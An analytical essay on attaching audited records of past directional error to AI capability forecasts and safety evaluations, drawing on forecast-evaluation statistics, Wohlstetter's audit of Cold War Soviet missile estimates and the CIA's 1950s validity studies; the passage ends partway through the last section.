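# Publishing Records of Past Bias with AI Risk Forecasts and Safety Evaluations

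## What a bias record is and the argument for publishing one

A bias record is a published account of how far, and in which direction, a source's past estimates missed, attached to its new ones. For example, a weather service might print under tomorrow's forecast that its last hundred forecasts for the town were two degrees too cold on average. The proposal is that people who make estimates about artificial intelligence should attach a bias record too, and that someone else should score their past estimates. It covers both forecasts of what AI will be able to do and evaluations of how dangerous it is, and the argument may be sound for only one of them.

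### The estimates and the people who act on them

A capability forecast is a dated, checkable prediction of what AI systems will be able to do, or of a measurable effect of AI, such as the revenue of the companies that sell it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is reached, roughly, when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Its arrival is harder to check than the date, since few companies will ever face exactly that choice. Other forecasts are easier to check. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually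 good records at predicting world events) forecast progress on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score.

A safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI system can or would cause serious harm, together with the judgment drawn from the results. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio tested the newest flagship model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in the weeks before the model's November release. The testers looked at skills that could help someone misuse biology and at how well the model's safeguards held.

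A record of past evaluations has to specify whether it scores the test result or the verdict, because a sound verdict can rest on a poor test. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to support it. For instance, Anthropic had relied partly on a small internal survey and had counted one missing answer as a no.

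Developers are the first to act on evaluations. OpenAI changed its model after SecureBio's interim findings. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a larger step. The company had thought that an earlier model might reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and after further testing it thought that the model did, a designation that calls for stronger safeguards. Public release is only one of the decisions that evaluations can affect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal use and external use as separate stages, each with its own precautions.

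Governments produce evaluations as well as read them. British and American government institutes jointly evaluated a Chinese model in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would each set up a federal regulator to run an evaluations regime and let the government block dangerous models. One would require approval before any release. Under such a law, biased evaluations would lead the regulator to allow dangerous models if they habitually understated risk, or to block harmless ones if they overstated it.

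Forecasts matter earlier, when people are deciding how urgent the subject is. Lifland and colleagues use their forecast date to argue for a pause in frontier development. A legislator weighing that advice might reasonably want to know whether their earlier dates were too early or too late, and by how much. They disclose part of the answer. Even under their most aggressive model, which was less than three months old, the pace of progress they now infer had less than a 4% chance.

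### Errors with a sign

The signed error of an estimate is the estimate minus the outcome, so it is negative for an underestimate and positive for an overestimate. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on a set of cybersecurity competition tasks was 62%. The actual best score was 82%, so the signed error was −20 points. For a set of real software problems, the median forecast was 88% and the outcome was 80.9%, a signed error of +7.1 points.

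The sign of a forecasting error depends on the quantity being measured, so a bias record needs to name that quantity. Someone who expects a milestone in 2030 and sees it in 2027 has an error of +3 years. They overestimated the wait but underestimated the speed of AI progress. Safety evaluations raise a different problem because their results are often categories. If a developer rates a model's danger as medium and later evidence puts it at high, the rating was one level too low. That error has a direction, but its size isn't very meaningful.

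Directional error, or bias, is a source's tendency to err in one direction, either too high or too low. A source can be biased in this sense through caution, habit or a bad method, without any intent to mislead.

Two invented forecasters show why direction matters separately from size. Ames and Boyle each predict the best AI score on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Outcome | Ames's forecast | Ames's error | Boyle's forecast | Boyle's error |
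|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 32 | −8 | 50 | +10 |
| 2 | 55 | 43 | −12 | 43 | −12 |
| 3 | 62 | 53 | −9 | 71 | +9 |
| 4 | 70 | 59 | −11 | 62 | −8 |
| 5 | 48 | 38 | −10 | 59 | +11 |
| 6 | 81 | 71 | −10 | 71 | −10 |
| Average size of error | | | 10 | | 10 |
| Average signed error | | | −10 | | 0 |

The two forecasters have the same average size of error. But adding 10 points to each of Ames's forecasts shrinks the errors to +2, −2, +1, −1, 0 and 0, an average miss of one point. No constant correction reduces Boyle's average miss. Any shift between 9 points down and 8 points up leaves it at exactly 10, and a bigger shift in either direction makes it worse. Adding 10 points, for example, raises it to nearly 11, because the correction improves the low forecasts but worsens the high ones. Boyle needs better information or a better method. Ames is more useful than Boyle, but only to a reader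 who knows the record.

The 10-point correction came from the same six forecasts it was then applied to, so the near-perfect fit was guaranteed. The correction is useful only if Ames misses in the same way on a seventh forecast.

### What bias is not

Boyle's case shows that bias and inaccuracy are different. A source can also be biased but very accurate, if its errors are tiny but always negative. Correcting those errors would be possible but hardly worth the effort.

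Miscalibration is a mismatch between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives ranges meant to contain the outcome nine times in ten, but half the outcomes fall outside them, as many above as below. The forecaster is badly overconfident but not biased in either direction, and wider ranges would fix the problem. Miscalibration can also have a direction. If a forecaster gives each of a set of milestones a 40% chance and AI systems pass 70% of them, the probabilities were too low as a group. A single case cannot show this, because a forecaster who gave an event a 30% chance may have been right to do so even if it happened.

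In practice, readers are most likely to confuse a bias record with a conflict-of-interest disclosure, because evaluators already publish such disclosures. METR (2026) opened its September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 by explaining that it worked under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit the text. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among the protocols for outside assessors working inside the company. Such disclosures are useful because they give readers grounds to suspect an error before the outcome is known. A bias record reports the errors found afterward. A conflict of interest also doesn't reliably predict the direction or size of an error. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that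 the leaders of AI companies, who have the plainest motive to exaggerate, were only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters and the general public predicted much slower progress than occurred.

### Three things a source could publish

The simplest bias record is a raw list of every past estimate beside its outcome. Epoch AI's analysis of the 2025 survey has tables of this kind. Readers can compute their own statistics from a raw list, including ones the publisher would rather leave out, but they have to do that work and decide which past cases resemble the new one.

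A summary of the direction and size of past errors saves readers from having to work out the bias themselves. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites people to a new round of the same survey and reports that forecasters in the earlier round were about right on benchmarks, underestimated revenue growth and overestimated public concern. This gives the direction of the errors but not their size. Todd gives both in a rule of thumb that what company leaders promise in six months will take between six and 18 months. A summary also depends on which errors are pooled. Averaging the survey's errors on revenue and public concern would partly cancel them out, making the bias look smaller than it was on either subject.

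The publisher can also release a forecast already corrected for past errors. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, provides an example from outside AI. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) prints its experts' median forecast beside a second figure, adjusted by what the group calls a "pessimism calibration".

Suppose Ames now makes a seventh forecast, of 60. The raw list would put the six old rows under it. The summary would read "six earlier forecasts, all too low, by 8 to 12 points". The corrected forecast would be 70. The corrected forecast is the easiest form to use but also the easiest to misuse, since a reader who has heard that Ames's forecasts tend to be too low may not realise that the 70 already allows for this, and may add the 10 points again to get 80. Strictly speaking, a corrected figure printed alone is not a bias record,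 because it doesn't show the past errors. Bright Line Watch avoids the problem by printing both the original and corrected numbers.

Any of the three could be audited, which here means that someone other than the source did the scoring under rules fixed before the outcomes were known. AI policy usually uses the word more broadly. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, but auditing a company's safety does not mean scoring old estimates against what happened.

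### The comparison with weapons estimates

AI forecasting has a short history, so the best long-run comparison comes from American intelligence. A National Intelligence Estimate, or NIE, is a formal judgment agreed among the US intelligence agencies, with any dissents recorded, and it often projects foreign forces years ahead. Many Cold War NIEs tried to forecast how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. The situation was fairly similar to AI forecasting today. The subject is secretive. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Estimates that are too high or too low can both do serious harm, and few outcomes settle a question. Those involved in or close to the estimating also have interests at stake, as armed services had budgets to defend and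 AI companies have products to release. The comparison is weak in several places, though. AI developers give evaluators access, though with conditions, while Soviet officials gave American analysts none. Missiles can eventually be counted, but a catastrophe that doesn't happen leaves nothing to count. AI can also change faster than missile forces, which took years to build, and a benchmark can go from very hard to nearly solved in two years. Only a small circle of officials with security clearances read NIEs, so NIEs are better evidence on whether a bias lasts than on how a wide public would respond to learning about one.

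### The argument in five premises

The case for publication runs as follows.

1. **Directional error can be measured.** There have to be enough past estimates with known outcomes to tell a lean from bad luck. This is harder than it sounds for evaluations, because a good warning can remove its own outcome. Once OpenAI had altered the model that SecureBio tested, nobody could learn what the original version would have led to.

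2. **Someone can score it impartially.** Outcomes do not always announce themselves. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A scorer would have to turn that "plausible" into a yes or a no, and both the company and its critics would care about the answer.

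3. **The error persists long enough to inform the next estimate.** Past bias is a guide only while its causes last. Todd reports having found and corrected, by the end of 2025, two habits that had made earlier forecasts too slow. If so, a reader who still adds a correction for slowness to Todd's newer forecasts will overshoot.

4. **Readers who know of the error decide better.** A regulator who learns that Ames runs 10 points low should move Ames's next number up by about 10. The regulator might instead ignore the record, or stop listening to Ames altogether, which would throw away the better source.

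5. **Publication does not change behaviour so much that it spoils the record or the forecast.** Ames, once scored in public, might improve. Ames might also start choosing easy questions, or pad every number upward to avoid another recorded miss, and then the old errors would describe a forecaster who no longer exists.

If all five hold, publishers of capability forecasts and safety evaluations should attach an audited bias record to them, at least where the cost of keeping one is modest.

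The first three premises concern whether a record contains usable information, and the last two concern what people do with it. Some forms of publication depend on these premises more than others. A raw list can do some good even if the third premise is doubtful, because readers can see from the dates that the errors are changing. A corrected forecast depends on that premise completely, since the publisher has already assumed that the old error will recur. The premises may also hold for one kind of estimate but not the other. Benchmark forecasts produce many outcomes within a year, which makes the first premise easier to satisfy, while verdicts about catastrophic risk produce very few.

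A reader who finds each of the five premises likely can easily overrate the argument as a whole. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

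## How to measure directional error

Testing the first premise requires choosing a formula for directional error and then judging whether the result reflects a consistent bias or chance. Both steps are open to dispute. For example, in one well-known set of Cold War forecasts, the average prediction of Soviet missile numbers was a third too low by one reasonable measure and two thirds too low by another.

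### Five measures

The simplest measure is the mean signed error. For n forecasts f with outcomes y, it is

mean signed error = sum of (f − y) ÷ n

Ames, the invented forecaster whose forecasts were always too low, has a mean signed error of −10 points. This measure is in the same units as the forecasts, so a reader can apply it directly. However, it works poorly when the outcomes differ greatly in size. A $5 billion error is serious for a company with $10 billion of revenue and trivial for one with $500 billion, but the average counts it the same in both cases.

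Dividing instead of subtracting solves that problem. The ratio f ÷ y is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0.67 for one that is a third too low. But averaging ratios can mislead. If a source forecasts half the true figure once and double the true figure once, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their average of 1.25 suggests that the source's forecasts are 25% too high. Percentage errors have the same defect. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that they change if the forecast and the outcome are swapped. A forecast of 10 for an outcome of 20 is 50% too low, while a forecast of 20 for an outcome of 10 is 100% too high.

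Taking the logarithm of the ratio restores the balance:

log ratio = ln(f ÷ y)

A forecast of half the true figure now gives −0.69 and a forecast of double gives +0.69, so the two cancel. This makes the log ratio the natural choice for quantities that grow exponentially, such as AI companies' revenue or the computing power used in training. It also converts into time. A forecast of half the outcome is one year behind if the quantity doubles every year, and less than eight months behind if it triples every year. The log ratio is undefined when the outcome is zero. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared language models' predictions with the number of people completing various programmes. The true number was zero in 209 of 608 cases, so the researchers added one to both the prediction and the outcome before taking the ratio.

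For yes/no questions, the equivalent of the mean signed error is

mean stated probability − share of events that happened

In the earlier example, each milestone was given a 40% chance and AI systems passed 70% of them, so the measured bias is −30 points. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) derives this bias as one part of a standard accuracy score. The score uses the square of the bias, which has no direction, so the paper recommends also reporting the signed value where direction matters. The signed value still misses overconfidence that runs in both directions. For example, if six of ten events given a 90% chance happen, and four of ten given a 10% chance happen, the average probability and the frequency are both 50%, so the measured bias is zero.

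The fifth measure can detect a lean that varies with the size of the forecast. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, fitted a straight line through past forecasts and outcomes:

outcome = a + b × forecast + residual

A source with no systematic error has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is 10, forecasts tend to be 10 too low. A slope above 1 means the forecasts are not extreme enough, so the high ones should be higher and the low ones lower, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. For Ames's six forecasts, the fitted line is 8.68 + 1.027 × forecast, which adjusts a new forecast of 60 to 70.3, almost the same as adding 10.

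The intercept is easy to misread when the slope isn't 1. In one set of business forecasts of US gross national product from 1953 to 1963, Mincer and Zarnowitz found an intercept of $33 billion and a slope of 0.95. The forecasts were on average only $11 billion too low. At the size GNP then was, the slope cancelled about two thirds of the intercept. The average amount by which forecasts run low is a + (b − 1) × the average forecast, and a bias record should give that figure and not the intercept alone. (Mincer and Zarnowitz subtract the forecast from the outcome, so their signs are the reverse of those used here.)

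The same line also shows how much of a source's error is systematic. Mincer and Zarnowitz split the average squared error into a part due to the constant lean, a part due to the wrong slope, and a remainder that no straight-line correction could remove. The constant lean accounted for 76% of the squared error in the same source's forecasts of consumer spending, but under 2% in its forecasts of industrial production. A forecaster's errors can therefore lean one way on one subject, like Ames's, and scatter evenly on another, like Boyle's.

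### Wohlstetter's 51 predictions

The best-known audit of directional error in weapons forecasting is *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), by the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter. It used newly declassified numbers to test a belief that many American writers on arms control held in the early 1970s, that the United States habitually exaggerated Soviet forces and then built weapons to match the exaggeration.

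The numbers came from the annual programme and budget statements that Secretaries of Defense made to Congress from 1962 to 1972. Wohlstetter took every long-term prediction of Soviet missile and bomber deployments that could be checked by mid-1972, and left out short-term ones that only predicted the completion of launchers already under construction. The statements were more useful than the intelligence estimates behind them because they gave precise figures and the Secretary used them to justify spending. They were also supposed to be cautious, as the Secretary had said that the top of the range was higher than the highest figure in the national intelligence estimates.

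Each prediction was a range. In February 1962, for example, the Secretary predicted that the Soviet Union would have between 350 and 650 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1967. It had about 570 by then, so the midpoint of 500 was 70 too low and the top of the range was 80 too high. Wohlstetter made the same two comparisons for all 51 predictions.

| | Intercontinental missiles | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Medium bombers | All |
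|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 51 |
| Low end above actual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Midpoint above actual | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| High end above actual | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Midpoint ÷ actual total (average) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.77 | |
| Predicted increase ÷ actual increase (average, at midpoint) | 0.33 | 0.47 | | | |

Only two of the 51 midpoints were above the outcome, whereas most would have been if the Secretaries had usually exaggerated. This result is hard to dispute as a description of these predictions, and it needs no statistical test because Wohlstetter counted every qualifying prediction, not a sample. The size of the bias, and whether it shows a general tendency, are harder to determine.

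### Totals and increases

The two figures for intercontinental missiles, 0.67 and 0.33, describe the same predictions. They differ because the Secretaries already knew much of the total they were predicting. By the time of a typical prediction, American intelligence had counted the launchers in service and could see others under construction. Nearly all of those would still exist at the target date, so the Secretaries had to forecast only the further increase.

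Suppose that 500 launchers are already in place or under construction, that the Secretary predicts a total of 667, and that the eventual total is 1,000. The ratio of totals is 0.67. But the Secretary predicted 167 new launchers and the Soviet Union built 500, so the ratio of increases is 0.33. In general, if s is the share of the final total that the forecaster already knew about,

ratio of totals = s + (1 − s) × ratio of increases

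As the share s approaches 1, the ratio of totals approaches 1 no matter how bad the forecasting is. Wohlstetter's two averages are consistent with an s of about one half. The signed error is −333 launchers on either basis, because the known 500 launchers cancel in the subtraction.

Comparing predicted and actual totals can make a forecaster who learns nothing appear to improve. In a 1976 essay reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), Wohlstetter imagined someone who predicts every year that an adversary will add 10 launchers, while the adversary adds 100. The ratio of the predicted total to the actual total is 10 to 100, or 0.10, in the first year and 910 to 1,000, or 0.91, in the tenth, although the forecast is 90 launchers short every year.

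Wohlstetter was replying to analysts who accepted that the Secretaries had underestimated but thought, because the ratio of totals was rising, that the Secretaries' predictions had improved. Measured by the average shortfall for each year of the forecast period, the missile predictions of 1962 to 1969 were about 80 launchers too low, and on the fitted trend the shortfall grew by nearly 13 launchers with each year's predictions. Most of that growth came early. Wohlstetter found no significant trend in either direction from 1965 onward, so the evidence that the predictions got worse is weaker for those years, though there is still no evidence of learning.

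Economic forecasts show a similar pattern. In the consumer spending forecasts that Mincer and Zarnowitz studied, the fitted slope was 0.93 for the level of spending, close to the ideal of 1, but 0.50 for the change from the year before. Errors in the starting figures explain part of the drop. Most of the apparent skill at forecasting levels came from knowing last year's level.

The same problem arises with forecasts of AI benchmarks. If the best current score is 60, a forecaster predicts 66 and the outcome is 80, the ratio of totals is a respectable 0.83, but the forecaster expected only 30% of the improvement. Totals are still useful to a military planner, who has to worry about the whole Soviet force, including old missiles, and to a regulator, who cares about what a model can do rather than how much it recently improved. But the increase is a better basis for judging the forecaster. The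 ratio of increases can become very large when the actual change is small, and it is meaningless when the forecast and the outcome move in opposite directions, so the signed error is safer in those cases.

An auditor also has to choose cases without looking at how they turned out. Mincer and Zarnowitz show that even unbiased and efficient forecasts vary less than outcomes do, because nobody can foresee every shock. An auditor who collected only the benchmarks on which AI improved most would therefore find underestimates even in the work of an excellent forecaster.

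### Why 51 predictions are not 51 tests

A sign test is the usual way to check whether a lopsided record could be luck. It assumes that the forecasts are independent and that each is equally likely to be too high or too low. On that assumption, the chance of two or fewer high midpoints out of 51 is about one in 1.7 trillion.

The assumption fails badly here. The predictions made in 1962, 1963, 1964 and 1965 all included a figure for 1967, and all four were too low, but they were all checked against the same outcome. A single Soviet decision to build more missiles than expected would make all four wrong, along with the predictions for 1968 and 1969. The same Soviet leadership also controlled all four weapon types.

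The predictions also relied on a shared theory. Around 1964 and 1965 the Soviet Union had roughly 200 intercontinental missiles, about as many as believers in "minimum deterrence" thought were enough to threaten a few American cities. Many American officials and scholars concluded that Soviet leaders thought the same way and had no wish to catch up. Wohlstetter gives this doctrine as a main reason the underestimates lasted so long. The explanation is plausible, but if one mistaken belief produced most of the 51 misses, most of them were not independent errors, and they are mainly evidence about that belief.

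The result of the sign test depends almost entirely on what counts as one trial.

| What counts as one independent trial | Trials | Chance of a result this low from an unbiased source |
|---|---|---|
| Each prediction | 51 | 1 in 1.7 trillion |
| Each year's statement, all low on balance | 11 | 1 in 2,048 |
| Each weapon type, all low on balance | 4 | 1 in 16 |
| The Soviet build-up as a whole | 1 | 1 in 2 |

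None of these rows is exactly right, because the statements of different years overlapped but new information arrived between them. A fair reading is somewhere in the middle of the table, where the evidence for a lean is suggestive or fairly strong, but the probability of a chance result is nowhere near as low as one in a trillion. The 1976 essay supports the missile shortfall with a *t*-test, another standard check, and reports that luck would produce a result so large less than once in a thousand times. The *t*-test also assumes independent errors, so this figure overstates the evidence.

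Economists have also treated related forecasts as independent. Mincer and Zarnowitz pooled 64 forecasts of years in which GNP rose and found that 43 were too low and 21 too high. Treating each forecast as a separate coin toss, they put the chance of so many underestimates at 0.4%. But the forecasts came from eight sources covering the same 11 years, and when one source underestimated a boom, most of the others probably did too.

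There is a rough formula for the damage. If every pair of errors has the same correlation r, then n forecasts contain about as much information about the average error as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 51 forecasts and a correlation of 0.2, that is fewer than five. Adding forecasts hardly helps, because the figure can never rise above 1 ÷ r, which here is five.

This limits the first premise. Suppose a source's errors scatter by 10 points (one standard deviation) around a lean of 3 points. If the errors are independent, it takes about 44 forecasts for the lean to reach twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking it seriously. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, no number of forecasts is enough. A survey that asks hundreds of people to forecast the state of AI at the end of one year, like the one that Epoch AI analysed, covers only one year of AI progress.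 If progress is unexpectedly fast that year, most of the answers will be too low together. Such a survey can reveal a very large lean, but detecting a modest one takes many rounds, preferably in years when the errors have different causes.

### Which quantities to count

In comments published alongside Wohlstetter's sequel, *Rivals, but No "Race"*, the arms-control specialists Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone called his audit selective. It counted missiles and bombers, but the danger from a missile also depends on its accuracy and on how many separately aimed warheads it carries. Halperin and Stone argued that the government had overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would advance in both areas.

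Paul Nitze, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense who broadly agreed with Wohlstetter, supplied a striking counterexample. He recalled that in the early 1960s American estimators had expected the Soviet Union to deploy about 2,000 long-range interceptors for shooting down missiles and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 it had deployed fewer than 100 of the long-range kind and none of the short-range kind. The first estimate was at least 20 times the actual number, and the second error cannot be expressed as a ratio because the outcome was zero. Nitze thought the forecast was partly self-defeating, because the United States built weapons to overwhelm the expected defences, which made those defences less worth building.

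Even among missiles, the direction of the error depends on the category. Wohlstetter notes that American predictions for 1963 had far too many intercontinental missiles but far too few shorter-range ones aimed at Europe, and that the two errors roughly cancelled. A record of only total missiles would have made the predictions look accurate. Errors can also cancel when a record covers a longer period. According to the CIA's history *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the underestimates of intercontinental launchers in the 1960s were about as large as the overestimates in the decade before. An article in The New York Review of Books disputed Wohlstetter's conclusion, asserting that over twenty years the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded even the worst case in the estimates.

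Wohlstetter's narrow claim still holds. For the 1960s, the audit refuted the idea that the United States overestimated Soviet missile and bomber numbers as a rule, though Halperin and Stone replied that hardly anyone had believed in *invariable* overestimation. The audit can't support a general claim that American intelligence underestimated the Soviet Union. Anyone who had used it to raise an estimate of missile defences would have made an estimate that was already much too high even worse. A bias record for AI has the same limitation. Bias in forecasts of benchmark scores is weak evidence about forecasts of economic effects.

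### Bias and prudence

A forecaster can also be right to aim consistently too high or too low. For example, if each missing dose of a drug does three times as much harm as each spare one, it makes sense for a hospital to stock more doses than it will most likely need.

The best number follows from a short argument. Raising the forecast by one unit saves the cost of underestimating if the outcome turns out to be higher, and adds the cost of overestimating if it doesn't. It pays to keep raising the number until these two expected costs are equal, which happens at

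best percentile = cost of underestimating ÷ (cost of underestimating + cost of overestimating)

If forecasting too low is penalised three times as heavily as forecasting too high, the best forecast is the 75th percentile (3 ÷ 4) of what the forecaster believes. Someone whose beliefs about a benchmark score follow a bell curve centred on 60, with a standard deviation of 10, should report about 67. If those beliefs are sound, the forecast will be too high three times out of four, and nearly 7 points too high on average. An auditor who knows only the forecasts and outcomes will conclude that the forecaster is biased.

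Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, treat this as one case of a wider family. Writing e for the outcome minus the forecast, they set the cost of an error at

α × |e|^p if the forecast is too low, and (1 − α) × |e|^p if it is too high

Here α is the weight on underestimates, between 0 and 1, and p controls how fast the penalty grows with the size of the miss. When p is 1, the best forecast is the percentile given by α, as in the rule above. When p is 2, large misses matter much more, and the best forecast is no longer a simple percentile. With the same three-to-one weights, the benchmark forecaster should then report about 64. The usual tests for bias assume that p is 2 and α is one half, so equal errors in either direction get the same penalty.

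Assuming that errors in both directions are equally bad makes a large difference to the results. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005), by the same three economists, examined 108 professional forecasters of US output growth, each with at least 20 quarters of predictions. Ninety of them underpredicted growth on average. Under the equal-harm assumption, 29 of the 108 failed a test for unbiasedness at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about five failures. The failure rate fell to about 5% once the test allowed for one kind of error being worse than the other, and overpredicting growth had to be only somewhat worse for these forecasters than underpredicting it.

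This is a serious challenge to bias records, but it doesn't show that the 108 forecasters were prudent. The economists inferred the consequences of the errors from the errors themselves, without asking the forecasters, and almost any steady lean looks rational under some value of α. The theory becomes testable only with further information, such as whether the forecasters ignored data that would have improved their predictions. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (Lee and Wang, 2023) offers a way to choose among many such checks. Elliott and colleagues also caution that their tests have little power with so few predictions per forecaster, so some forecasters may have passed only because their records were short.

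One useful check is to calculate how much worse errors in one direction would have to be than errors in the other to justify the estimates. Two of Wohlstetter's 51 midpoints were too high, so the midpoint behaved like roughly the 4th percentile. For that to be the best single number for the country, overestimating Soviet forces would have to be about 24 times as harmful as underestimating them. Few defence planners would have agreed that it was. The people making the estimates may have faced different consequences, however. The 1976 essay describes how overestimating became disreputable, in a way that ordinary error was not, after the embarrassment of predicting a Soviet missile lead that never appeared. Low figures were also useful to the Secretary when the armed services asked for more weapons. An estimate that is prudent for its author can still mislead readers, and it should be judged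 by how its errors affect them.

A source can solve this in practice by declaring in advance which percentile a number represents. An auditor can then check the declaration against the results. About three quarters of outcomes should fall below a stated 75th percentile. If only half do, the source's figures have been too low, even though its errors look balanced. The source could also publish its median beside the cautious figure, so that readers who weigh overestimates and underestimates differently can choose between them.

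The same reasoning applies to safety evaluations that end in a yes or a no. If missing a dangerous model is three times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator should raise the alarm whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. Suppose 100 models each have a 30% chance of being dangerous. The evaluator should flag all of them, and about 70 will turn out to be harmless. A record of about 70 false alarms and no misses looks extremely pessimistic, but flagging nothing would be worse, because it would miss about 30 dangerous models, which is as bad as 90 false alarms. Counting errors by direction can't distinguish a sound cautious policy from exaggerated fear, so the evaluator has to state a probability along with the verdict.

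### Dates that have not arrived

Many of the most important AI forecasts are dates, such as the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. A date forecast has no signed error until the event happens. Scoring only the forecasts that have resolved gives the wrong answer.

Suppose a forecaster predicted in 2020 that seven milestones would all arrive in 2027, but they actually arrive one a year from 2024 to 2030. The errors, measured as forecast year minus actual year, are +3, +2, +1, 0, −1, −2 and −3, which average zero. An audit at the end of 2026 would cover only the three milestones that had arrived, with errors of +3, +2 and +1. The auditor would report that the forecaster expects AI progress two years too late on average, and a reader who then moved the remaining forecasts two years earlier would make them less accurate.

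Forecasts whose dates have already passed create a similar problem. If someone predicted a milestone for 2024 and it still hasn't happened at the end of 2026, the forecast is known to be more than two years too early. It has no final error, though, so a table of resolved forecasts leaves it out. Both omissions remove cases in which the forecaster expected progress too soon, so both make forecasters seem to have expected slower progress than they did. For example, Halperin and Stone report that in 1967 the Secretary of Defense said China might test a long-range missile before the end of the year, and that the first test came in 1973. An audit in 1970 that counted only resolved forecasts would have left this one out, although the test was already at least two years late.

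An auditor can avoid much of the distortion by recording limits on the errors that aren't yet known. At the end of 2026, the four milestones not yet reached can be reached in 2027 at the earliest, so their errors will be zero or negative. Because these are four of the seven errors, the median can't be positive, and the auditor can already rule out that the typical forecast was too late.

Asking for probabilities by a fixed date is simpler still. The question "Will this milestone arrive by the end of 2026?" can be resolved for all seven milestones on the same day, including those that never happen. A forecaster who gave each milestone a 43% chance would show almost no bias, since three of the seven had arrived.

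## Who keeps the score, and what counts as an error

Wohlstetter could rely on counts of missile launchers, but no such counts exist for the stability of a government or the intentions of its leaders. In the 1950s the American intelligence agencies tried to grade their own judgments on all of these subjects, and they continued for about seven years. Their experience is a good test of the second premise, that someone can score estimates impartially.

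### The validity studies of 1955 to 1962

After what many saw as an intelligence failure at the start of the Korean War, U.S. intelligence agencies began writing "postmortems" on their estimates. These listed gaps in the information behind an estimate but did not assess whether its conclusions were right. In April 1955 the chairman of the Intelligence Advisory Committee, made up of the agencies' heads, proposed a further review of each estimate, usually six months to a year later, to check it against events. The committee agreed, and the agencies called these reviews "validity studies."

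The agencies evaluated their own work. Whenever they revised an estimate, each contributing agency submitted a critique of the old version along with its material for the new one. The Board of National Estimates, the senior panel responsible for NIEs, combined the critiques and negotiated the wording with the agencies. By 1962 they had completed about 150 studies, covering more than 200 estimates.

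Most studies had a one- or two-page summary with no percentages. Reviewers generally classed a judgment as valid, flawed or too early to call. A percentage would have required a list of every judgment and a rule for marking each one, and archival research has found no sign of such a rule.

Most of the studies concluded that the main judgments had been sound, though reviewers spent more effort on the mistakes than on the successes. Without a rule for what counted as an error, reviewers could be generous or harsh. They excused several developments missed by an estimate of Soviet science as the kind that intelligence does not expect to predict. But they called the most important judgment in an estimate on Algeria incorrect, even though it gave a "somewhat better than even chance" of a settlement within a year, and a single failure can't show that such a probability was wrong.

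The last known validity study dates from June 1962. No public document explains the decision to stop. Kent (1975), the historian who ran the Office of National Estimates for most of this period, recalled that the office was dismayed that it had not done a more convincing job, and "much relieved" when the committee let the work peter out.

### The 1958 review of the Soviet estimates

In May 1958, Kent's deputy, Abbot Smith, finished the most ambitious of the studies, the CIA's *A Study of National Intelligence Estimates on the USSR 1950-1957*. Smith reread about 85 estimates, many of which he had helped to produce. He tried to read them as a reasonably intelligent customer would, ignoring the escape clauses. He concluded that an objective study was possible on only a few points, and that the result should stay inside the office.

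The United States still didn't know many facts about the Soviet Union of five or ten years earlier, so Smith often had to compare an old estimate with a newer one. This tests whether the agencies were consistent but not whether they were right. For example, the agencies estimated in 1954 and 1955 that the Soviet Union could have an intercontinental missile in 1960–61 at the earliest. Smith listed this as an error because they had since moved the date to 1958–59. The first such missile entered service in 1960, so the old date was about right and the newer one was less accurate.

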